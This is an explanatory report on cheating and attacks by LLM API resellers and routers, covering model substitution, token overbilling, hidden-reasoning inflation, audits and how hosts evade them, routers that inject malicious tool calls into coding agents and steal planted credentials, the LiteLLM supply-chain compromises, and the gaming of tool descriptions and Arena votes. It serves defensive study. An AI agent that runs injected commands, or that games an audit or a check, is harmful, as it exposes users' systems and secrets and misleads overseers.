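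The six cases in the first four rows look like attempts to save money. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5 while its replies resembled those of GLM-4-9B. But in the four cases in the last three rows, the closest match was a larger or newer model, which would make little sense as cheating. Careless set-up or errors in the test may explain some of the mismatches.

Test errors probably do not explain all 11. In trials on the team's own set-ups, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm. The real error rate could be higher, because the trials covered only three models and three kinds of substitution.

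The two services that appeared to run GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is much closer than such a small model should come. The resellers may have used the real model for some requests, or the program may have matched the services to the wrong model.

Services that passed the fingerprint test could also perform badly. All three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The resellers' scores were almost identical, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting.

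The 46% figure describes three resellers, not the whole market, and does not show what those resellers intended. The study is still good evidence that customers of unofficial resellers often do not get what they paid for.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten unnamed commercial services that sell access to several developers' models. Their program learned to recognise 24 models from features such as the number and length of reasoning steps, and correctly identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5.

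Nine of the ten services offered GPT-5. The program attributed 89–97% of replies to that model at five of them, but only 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% at the other four. A middling score could mean that a service swaps the model for some requests, or that it alters requests in ways that change the replies' style.

### Why a price per token rewards overreporting

A host can overstate the token count without changing the reply. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the same word could be split into four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees "Damascus" either way, so a dishonest host can report four tokens and double the charge.

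If a host charges *r* per token and spends *c* to generate each one, it makes a profit of (*r* − *c*)*n* on a reply of *n* tokens that it reports honestly. If it reports *m* tokens instead, its profit is *rm* − *cn*. Each extra reported token adds its full price to the profit, because the host spent nothing generating it.

Suppose a host charges $30 per million tokens and spends $20 to generate them. A 400-token reply brings in 1.2 cents, of which 0.4 cents is profit. If the host reports 440 tokens instead, the bill rises by 10% and the profit by 30%.

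Competition can make overreporting more attractive. A host could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. Customers would pay the same for each reply, but the host would look cheaper. Under the price rule that OpenRouter used until autumn 2026, halving the price would have quadrupled the host's weight in the router's random draw.

Customers can count the tokens in visible text if the developer has published the program that splits text into tokens. But a model does not always use the standard split, so a host can claim that the model used an unusual one. Velasco and colleagues considered making hosts reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, which would expose many false splits as implausible. They proved that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

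A dishonest host can still overcharge without finding the longest split. In an experiment on a small Llama model set to give unusually random replies, a simple shortcut let the host overcharge by up to 11.2% under a loose standard of plausibility and up to 0.28% under a strict one. Velasco and colleagues demonstrated the technique only on their own machines.

They propose charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight characters however a host splits it into tokens. At $30 per million tokens and an average of a quarter of a token per character, the equivalent price is $7.50 per million characters. They prove that, if every character costs the same, this is the only pricing rule based on adding up a price for each token that removes the incentive to misreport the split. Hosts' profits would be less predictable, since their costs would still depend on the number of tokens.

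### Paying for text nobody sees

Charging by the character does not help if the customer cannot see the text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often charge for these steps but show only a summary. A customer who receives a short answer can be billed for many times as many hidden tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for hiding the steps, including to stop competitors from training on them.

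Even an honest host can profit from too much reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a host that can run its model with little reasoning or a lot. The host charges 25% more than its costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Little reasoning | A lot of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
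| Cost to the host | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Host's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Customer's benefit after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |

The only competing host is so expensive for its quality that the customer stays with the first host in both cases. The first host therefore chooses a lot of reasoning, which quadruples its profit and halves the customer's benefit. In experiments with open models, Velasco and colleagues found that this incentive could make the market up to 19% inefficient. The host in the example does all the work it charges for, so auditing its token counts would reveal no overcharging.

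Most bills in Lin and colleagues' tests were consistent with the services' own figures. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten services charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. But this check relies on the token counts that the services report. One of the eight reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service did on the same tests. It may have served a wordier model, lengthened the replies, or overreported the tokens, and its bill would match its reported figures in each case.

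### Making the model write more

A seller can also increase the bill by making a model write longer replies. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on open models in their own laboratory. All five made replies more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Some replies were noticeably repetitive, but the two least conspicuous methods produced text that a judging model classified as natural 97% of the time.

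Lengthening replies earns less per token than overreporting their length because the seller has to pay to generate the extra text. If the host in the earlier example lengthens a 400-token reply to 4,000 tokens, its profit rises from 0.4 cents to 4 cents. Reporting the 400-token reply as 4,000 tokens would earn it 11.2 cents, but anyone who counted the words would notice.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test for artificially long replies that needs only ordinary access to a service. The auditor asks a question twice, once normally and once with a request for more explanation. An honest service should give a much longer reply the second time, but the request makes less difference if the seller is already lengthening replies. On open models, the test flagged sellers 85% of the time, averaged over sellers that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their replies. It wrongly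 flagged fewer than 2% of honest set-ups on average.

The team then tested 15 live services that sold OpenAI models and flagged seven. The team does not present the flags as proof that any service deliberately lengthened its replies. They should be read with caution because six of the seven services had the lowest score that counts as a warning. A service can reach that score if just three of its 20 replies grow by 60% or less when the auditor asks for more explanation.

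None of the four services selling GPT-4o mini showed signs of lengthening, while seven of the 11 selling other models did. The newer models may respond less to a request for more explanation than the open models on which the team set its thresholds. All 15 services were third parties, so the results do not show how OpenAI's own service would score.

### How far can an audit go?

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a statistical test for overreported counts. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write the same text, and subtracts this from the reported number to get the excess *E*. The auditor keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

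new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λE*),

where *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. If *λ* is 0.05 and a host adds two tokens to every reply, *M* grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 replies. In theory, an honest host has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor flags any host that does. In experiments, the test caught dishonest hosts within about 70 replies. It requires the model's token probabilities, which a customer of a closed model usually cannot get.

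In experiments, Hoque and colleagues attacked this test and two others designed for hidden reasoning, CoIn and PALACE. CoIn checks whether the reasoning a host submits is relevant to the answer, and PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and answer.

| Test | What the auditor checks | What the customer wants to know | Average or total inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|
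| CoIn | Whether the submitted reasoning fits the answer | Whether the model produced that reasoning for this request | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | How many tokens the model used | 247% |
| Velasco and colleagues' test | Whether counts look right over many replies | Whether each bill is right | 51% |

Inflating counts by 1,469% would turn an honest $100 charge into $1,569. This figure comes from the most permissive case. After obvious improvements to the auditor's checks, the best remaining attack still inflated counts by 985%. The 247% figure depends on the host supplying the data that the auditor uses to train its predictor.

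Hoque and colleagues call the difference between the middle columns the "proxy gap". In each case, the auditor checks something related to the token count, using evidence the host controls. A host that knows the test can try false reports in private and submit one that passes. The auditor can make this harder by keeping part of the test secret until the host has submitted its evidence. In one experiment, this cut the share of fabricated reasoning that passed from 73% to at most 28%.

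*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test for swapped models that asks for random numbers or strings. The answers help identify the model because each model has slight preferences even when it is supposed to choose at random. The test can also estimate what share of requests a service sends to another model. For pairs of models distinct enough to tell apart, it detected a swap 85% of the time when 30% of requests went to another model, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

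But the test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that were running the same model, because the hosts differed in numerical precision or software. A flagged difference therefore does not prove that either host cheated. A dishonest seller may also be able to fool the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

Verifiable computation avoids much of this guesswork by making the host prove what it ran. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, keep the cost down by asking for proof on only a small random sample of requests:

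1. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a kind of sealed record that it cannot change later.
2. An auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary customers.
3. For each reply, the host also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens.
4. The auditor then asks for proof of how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would produce at full precision. The host can prove this without revealing the model.

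Honest hosts show small differences caused by rounding, while a different or heavily compressed model produces larger ones. Suppose a host cheats on 10% of requests, and the proof exposes only 1% of the dishonest replies. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of catching the host, and the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

A large service could easily handle that many checks, and the prototype slowed the service by only about 1%. Detecting a host that cheated on 1% of requests would take about 30,000 checks, but such a host would gain much less.

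IMMACULATE works only if the host cooperates and cannot recognise the auditor's requests. An unofficial reseller that hides its supplier has little reason to cooperate. The audit shows that the host ran the model in its sealed record, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the model it advertised. For a closed model, only the developer could do so. A host that runs far more reasoning than a question needs would also pass, because it did run that reasoning.

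### The router operator's own interest

A customer who asks for GPT-5 and gets GLM-4-9B has a clear complaint, but one who lets a router choose has agreed in advance to accept different models and has no obvious way to tell a poor choice from one that serves the operator's interests.

Whether an operator gains by sending more or fewer queries to the strong model depends on how it charges. If the operator of the flat-price writing assistant from earlier cuts the strong model's share of queries from 20% to 10%, its costs fall from $5.60 to $3.80 per 1,000 queries, and it keeps the difference. Customers pay the same and may get worse answers.

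An operator that takes a percentage of spending has the opposite incentive, but a weaker one. With the 5% fee assumed earlier, raising the share from 20% to 30% would earn it only 9 cents more per 1,000 queries, a twentieth of what the flat-price operator gains by lowering the share by the same amount.

OpenAI had this interest when it put a router in front of paying ChatGPT users in 2025, but in the documented cases of unannounced switching, it changed models for safety reasons. Saving money is a legitimate purpose of a router, but an operator is misreporting if it promises the best model for each question and secretly sets the threshold to suit its own budget.

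An operator may also favour a company it owns or has a deal with. Google supplied the software that many websites used to choose which ad to show, and favoured its own exchange, which competed to fill their ad space. In April 2025, in *United States v. Google*, the federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both products and illegally tied them together. She rejected a further claim about tools for advertisers.

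Her opinion describes several ways the software favoured the exchange. "First Look" gave Google's exchange the first chance to buy an advertising space. "Last Look" let the exchange see its rivals' best offer before deciding whether to beat it. From 2019, Google also stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for its exchange than for others. The exchange kept its fee at about 20% for years, which the judge treated as evidence of monopoly power.

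A router whose owner also runs models would be in a similar position. It could offer each request to its own host first, or let that host see competitors' prices before setting its own. Meta makes models and is reportedly developing a router, so it would face this conflict of interest directly. Stripe's interest in OpenRouter is less direct because its main business is payments, and OpenRouter has promised not to favour any model or host.

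The comparison is limited because developers can usually leave a router more easily than websites could leave Google's software. Websites needed that software to get live bids from the exchange. A developer can often leave a router by changing a web address and an access key, and can buy directly from the hosts. An operator that favours bad or expensive models therefore risks losing customers if they can detect it.

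Router operators have an incentive to abuse their position, but so far there is no comparable evidence that they do. The audits of resellers tested whether customers got the model they had asked for, not whether a router chose fairly on their behalf. The case against Google drew heavily on internal documents and employees' testimony. A router's customers see only the model it chose, and would need to know how it scored the alternatives to check whether it had favoured one.

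## What can an intermediary gain by reading or changing the traffic?

A reseller can make money by mislabelling a model or inflating a bill, but the text of a request can be worth much more. It may contain a password or a company's unpublished code, and the reply may contain a command that a computer will run without human approval. An intermediary can copy the text or rewrite the command while still supplying the right model at the right price.

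### Why encryption does not keep the router out

Encryption protects the connections on either side of a router from outsiders who tap the line, but it does not hide the text from the router itself (Crosley, 2026, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*). The customer enters the router's address as the destination, so the first encrypted connection ends there. The router decrypts the request, decides where to send it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the next company.

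A request may also pass through several routers. In Crosley's example, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter picks a model host. The reseller, the aggregator, OpenRouter and the host can all read the text, but the developer set up a connection only to the reseller. If the aggregator changes a reply, the reseller passes it on without knowing, because the reply contains no proof of what the model wrote.

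Fireworks AI's *Inference providers vs API routers* points out that a router can promise to keep no data itself, but the request still reaches a host with its own policies. It also describes copying live requests to evaluate models or collect datasets as standard industry practice that leaves no trace in the customer's logs. Fireworks AI is a host that competes with routers, so it has an interest in making them look risky, but its point about privacy promises applies to any chain of companies.

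### What is worth taking

Agents have made this traffic more valuable. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, then sends the results to the model so that it can choose the next step. One session can therefore expose much of what is on a developer's computer, including:

- **Passwords and access keys.** A thief can use the victim's cloud account, spend the victim's credit with a model company, empty a digital wallet, or sell the key to someone else.
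- **Private code and documents.** These may contain trade secrets. The model's replies also have value as training material, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* connects the resale of model access with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.
- **Control over commands.** Whoever changes a tool call can decide what the agent runs, and may gain access to everything the agent can reach.

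A criminal who uses a stolen key to access a model avoids both the bill and the payment trail, and any suspension falls on the key's owner. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that a paid account leaves such a trail, and that model companies close accounts they link to malicious activity.

### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour on live services. They bought access to 28 routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

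The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, isolated so that harmful commands could do no damage. According to Crosley, the agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call it received. The sandbox recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and programs, and a separate AI agent classified the suspicious cases as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

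The team also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a digital wallet containing a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These belonged to the researchers, so nobody else had a legitimate reason to use them.

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
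| Led to someone using a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to someone emptying the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The team counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call so that the agent would run a command or install software under an attacker's control. They counted a planted AWS credential only if they could trace later AWS activity to it. The wallet held less than $50.

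These attacks happened on public services, although the accounts and credentials in the test belonged to the researchers. In some cases the thief may have been a company further along the chain, not the router the researchers chose.

The results are weak evidence on whether paying for a router makes it safer. If the 28 paid routers were a random sample, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%. None of them led to the use of a planted credential, but a sample of 28 would contain no such cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers were as bad as free ones in this respect.

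The counts are probably too low for the routers the team tested. A router that copies a password but never uses it looks the same as an honest one. The two routers that acted only under certain conditions could have passed a short trial, and others may have had conditions that the tests did not meet. Still, the researchers detected none of the behaviours on this list in at least 374 of the 400 free routers.

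These rates are not reliable estimates for routers in general. Crosley reports that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that most of the 400 free routers used one of two free software templates. The study excluded private and corporate routers and did not test OpenRouter.

### How an honest router can expose its customers

A router can unintentionally put its customers at risk by buying access from someone it has not checked. Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of this problem.

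Researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI access key in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators used. Strangers then used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex, and at least one session exposed several other credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had used the key.

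In the other study, the researchers set up poorly protected decoy relays, which are servers that pass requests to a model. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 internet addresses. Other operators then began sending their traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens.

That traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, and exposed 99 different credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the user had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. The researchers could have taken control of those sessions by changing a command, but they kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, according to Crosley.

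The people in these sessions had not chosen the researchers' relays. An operator who finds free access to a model can resell it at a profit, and neither that operator nor the customers know who is reading the requests. So even if a customer checks the first router's reputation, a relay further along the route may still read their requests.

### Can the customer block a changed command?

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without help from a router or model company. A policy gate blocks commands that fetch files from unapproved websites or install unapproved software. Anomaly screening scores each command for suspicious features. A permanent log helps the customer work out afterwards what an attack exposed, but does not stop the attack.

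Crosley gives the results for the first two. One kind of subtler attack was designed to look more like ordinary software installation, and the other to act only under certain conditions.

| Defence | Plain attacks caught | Disguised installations caught | Conditional attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
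| Anomaly screening, set to give fewer false alarms | 43.5% | Almost none | Not given | 1% |

The gate appears to work very well against attackers who don't know about it, but in a simple further test, an adaptive attacker got past it in 100% of samples. The researchers generated all the samples with their own scripts, so the scores may not carry over to real attacks. Liu and colleagues recommend the gate as a coarse filter for obvious dangers, not as protection against someone who has studied it.

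Anomaly screening would also annoy users with false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent that issues 200 harmless commands in a day would trigger about 13 of them, and a user who sees that many may start approving flagged commands without reading them.

None of these defences stops an intermediary from copying a password, because copying does not change what the customer receives. Liu and colleagues want model companies to sign their replies so that customers can detect changes, but a signature would not protect secrets in the request either.

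In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would act on changed commands. They wrote 400 harmful actions by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and compromising the software a project depends on. They then replayed recorded work on three real programming tasks, adding one harmful action to each run.

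With no extra defences, the agents blocked none of the harmful actions, whether the router's changes were obvious or subtle. Stricter built-in settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model only to read files, but that instruction could not stop a harmful action inserted by the router. Some agents can have another model review a command before running it, but in these tests the review also passed through the dishonest router.

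The study that found the zero left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions. A careful person might have stopped some of them. But someone who judged an agent only by its finished work could easily miss the attack. In tests of Claude Code with four models, the share of tasks it completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues then added defences to Claude Code. A list of approved websites and software packages blocked 31–44% of the harmful actions, compared with 100% for the policy gate in the April study. The difference is largely due to the samples, since the list can catch only actions that involve a website or a package, and many of the 400, such as putting a bug into a file, need not involve either.

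Reviewer models did somewhat better when the researchers connected to them directly instead of through the router. The reviewers blocked 39–64% of the harmful actions, depending on the model and how subtle the change was. However, between 9% and 53% of the actions they blocked were harmless.

This was a laboratory experiment with three tasks, and the team ran each combination once, so the exact percentages could differ in other settings. The failure without extra defences is more likely to hold, since it occurred with all four agents and arose simply because they had no way to tell the model's reply from the router's version of it.

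### When attackers target the router

A company can avoid an outside operator by running its own router. A popular choice is LiteLLM, free software that connects an application to many model companies. But that router still holds the keys to all the company's model accounts, so one successful attack can expose them all.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were not affected.

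Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe the attackers had first compromised Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its own software for security problems. LiteLLM ran Trivy in an environment that also contained its publishing credentials, so the attackers were able to take them. Help Net Security attributes the incident to a different technique, but LiteLLM had direct access to the evidence.

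Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues treat the March attack as a large-scale example of the power to rewrite commands. The malicious code may well have given the attackers that power, but LiteLLM's notice describes stolen secrets, not altered replies. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Not all of those credentials were necessarily used.

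A separate flaw in LiteLLM let someone without an account read its database and potentially access the credentials it managed, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208*. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited the flaw in late April, within days of its becoming public. On 8 May the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists 11 May as the deadline for dealing with it.

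Researchers found more weaknesses over the following months. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user, such as an employee or customer, take LiteLLM's model access keys by making it send them to a destination of the user's choice. Crosley counts this among eleven LiteLLM advisories added to a Python security database on 1 October, most of them public since June, and mentions no attack that used the flaw. None of the eleven advisories lists LiteLLM's releases since mid-August as affected.

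Some owners had barely protected their routers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet. Roughly 290 of them accepted a default master key or required no login. Criminals can look for the same installations.

A second malicious release followed on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key in a file that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and publish the malicious version, this time in the official container images as well as on PyPI. LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour 45 minutes and removed the images almost an hour later.

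Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services as the malware's targets. Wang found that the attacker had searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for keys to model services.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach. Wiz said this fitted a pattern known as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's cloud account and leave the victim with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

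### One credential compared with one rerouted query

LLMjacking and rerouting attacks both make someone else pay for computation, but on very different scales. In the writing-assistant example, moving a query from the weak model to the strong one costs the company an extra 1.8 cents. A user who does this gets at most a better answer, and a router operator with a 5% fee earns less than a tenth of a cent from the change.

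Strangers got 100 million tokens from the single key that Liu and colleagues leaked. At $5 per million, the input price on the most expensive tier in the price list above, those tokens would cost $500, or more if the model wrote some of them. A user would have to reroute almost 28,000 queries to shift the same cost.

| Gain from one success | Approximate value | Rerouted queries that shift the same cost |
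|---|---|---|
| One rerouted query | 1.8 cents | 1 |
| The planted wallet | Less than $50 | Fewer than 2,800 |
| The leaked model key, at the assumed price | $500 | 28,000 |

A thief would probably get less than $500 for the key, because buyers of stolen access expect a discount and the owner may cancel the key at any time. Even at a tenth of its value, it would sell for $50. An AWS credential could be worth more if it also opens a company's files or lets the thief run other services.

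A dishonest operator can also steal credentials easily, since customers send them without being asked. Suppose a router handles 1,000 agent sessions, and one in 100 exposes a key that the operator can sell for $50. The operator makes $500. If each session contains 100 queries and the operator instead moves all of them from the weak model to the strong one, it earns an extra $90 from its 5% fee.

The operator's potential losses matter more than this difference. Someone who runs a free router anonymously can close it after a complaint and open another. OpenRouter would put its whole business at risk if it stole a few keys. An attacker who breaks into a well-known router gets the same access as its operator without having the operator's reputation to protect, but may still be prosecuted. According to Martin, Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the hacking group linked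 to the March attack on LiteLLM.

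## Can the descriptions, scores and ratings that guide selection be manipulated?

A seller can influence an AI system's choices by shaping what the system reads about its product or the ratings the system learns from. The seller doesn't need to stand between the user and the model, as an intermediary must to steal a key or rewrite a command. Shaping these inputs is the closest parallel to search engine optimisation, the work of making web pages rank higher, and it ranges from helpful descriptions to lies.

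### Descriptions of tools

A model choosing a tool typically sees the tool's name, its maker's description and a list of the inputs it accepts. Nothing guarantees that this text matches what the tool does. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on data about 177,000 MCP tools. Agents also rely on this kind of text to choose skills, which are folders of instructions. According to *@skills* (2026), an agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the rest if the description seems relevant.

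In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's description affects how often models use it. They gave a model two copies of the same tool, changed one description, and counted how often the model used each copy correctly. They ran every test in both orders because models can favour the first tool listed. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

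After the most extensive changes, ten models on average used the edited tool in 56.3% of cases and the original in 18.3%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The effect was unusually large for two models. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1, and the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was about 11 to 1.

Users lost nothing in these tests, because the two copies did the same job. GPT-4.1 completed about 81% of the tasks with or without the changes. The maker of the tool that the model did not choose would lose out.

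*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic competition, with five real tools for each of ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking email addresses. A language model repeatedly revised one tool's name and description based on how often agents had chosen it. As a defence, the researchers had the agent's model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing a tool. They then let the attacker adapt.

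| Model choosing the tool | Normal share | Share after manipulation | With neutral rewriting | With neutral rewriting and an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

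The third column gives the best of up to ten versions for each tool, which exaggerates the smaller gains, but most of the increases are too large to be luck. Using the same boasts for every tool worked better than the automated method on five of the six models, though neutral rewriting removed more of the boasts' effect than of the automated method's. The rewriting left tool names unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names also strongly influence the choice.

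Suppose agents make 100,000 calls a day, split evenly among five tools that each charge 1 cent a call. Each tool's maker earns $200 a day. If one maker rewrites its description and its share of calls rises to 50%, it earns $500, while the other four fall to $125 each. Editing a description costs almost nothing, so the main deterrent is what the maker would lose if caught, which may be nothing if the directory has no rule against boasting.

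Manipulation is more serious if the tool is harmful. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) presents an automated method of writing descriptions for malicious tools, which succeeded in up to 92% of attempts. Participants in its user study could not tell these descriptions from honest ones. Like the two 2025 studies, this was an experiment.

### What real tool directories contain

Many real tools have carelessly written descriptions, which makes deliberate manipulation hard to identify. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found that most had defects in their descriptions. About 73% had repeated tool names. Developers often treated the description as an afterthought to the code, which made their tools harder for agents to find and use correctly.

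A maker who fixes such defects may win more traffic while also helping users, so a sudden rise in a tool's share is weak evidence of cheating.

*@skills* cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% had "tool-poisoning" vulnerabilities. Tool poisoning means putting instructions in a tool's description to hijack the agent. This figure does not measure how many tool makers exaggerate to take business from rivals. None of these studies documents a real company using a deceptive description to win tool calls.

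### Votes on model answers

Some routers learn from public votes on which model gives better answers. Developers need many examples of good and bad answers to train a router, and expert grading is expensive. *Meta-Router* (2025) describes people's preferences as a cheaper but often biased alternative.

The clearest link between votes and routing is Max, a router released in February 2026 by Arena, which runs the leaderboard long known as Chatbot Arena. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes the router as powered by more than 5 million votes. Max sends each request to the model it predicts will handle that request best.

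On the leaderboard, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into scores. If two models score *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win this share of their contests, leaving ties aside:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied how false votes could change the ranking. A given model appeared in about 1% of contests, so someone who cast false votes only when it appeared would waste most of their effort. But Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote also affects the scores of models that were not in the contest. If one model loses a vote, earlier wins against it count for less.

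The team ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 false votes moved a model up about ten places on average if the attacker voted in every contest, and about four if the attacker voted only in those that included the model. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to recognise the unnamed models from their answers, the average gain was three to five places.

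*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that 126 false votes could lift the model in 129th place by one position, and 1,246 could lift it by 50. An attacker would need to take part in more contests than that, because these figures count only contests in which the attacker detected the target model. If the model appears in 1% of contests, collecting 126 such votes takes about 12,600 contests.

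Most of these gains were far down the list. Moving from 92nd place to 82nd might bring a small developer some publicity, but would probably not make a router choose its model over one of the leaders. Min and colleagues cite an estimate that climbing one place near the top would take more than 20,000 contests if the attacker used only those that included the target model.

The defences were only partly effective. When the team discarded votes that contradicted the models' past records, the most effective attacks still gained at least six places. A check for unusual voters caught some attacks, but an attacker who adapted to it cut the detection rate to 20% while keeping more than 85% of the gain.

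In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* reported that rankings based on Arena data were still vulnerable to dishonest voting and to strategic choices of which models to enter and which questions to ask. Its main results assume that the attacker can identify the models. The dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard, and tests on live rankings have not yet been done.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

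Even when votes are honest, a developer can also gain by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

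Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. To demonstrate this on the live site, the team entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

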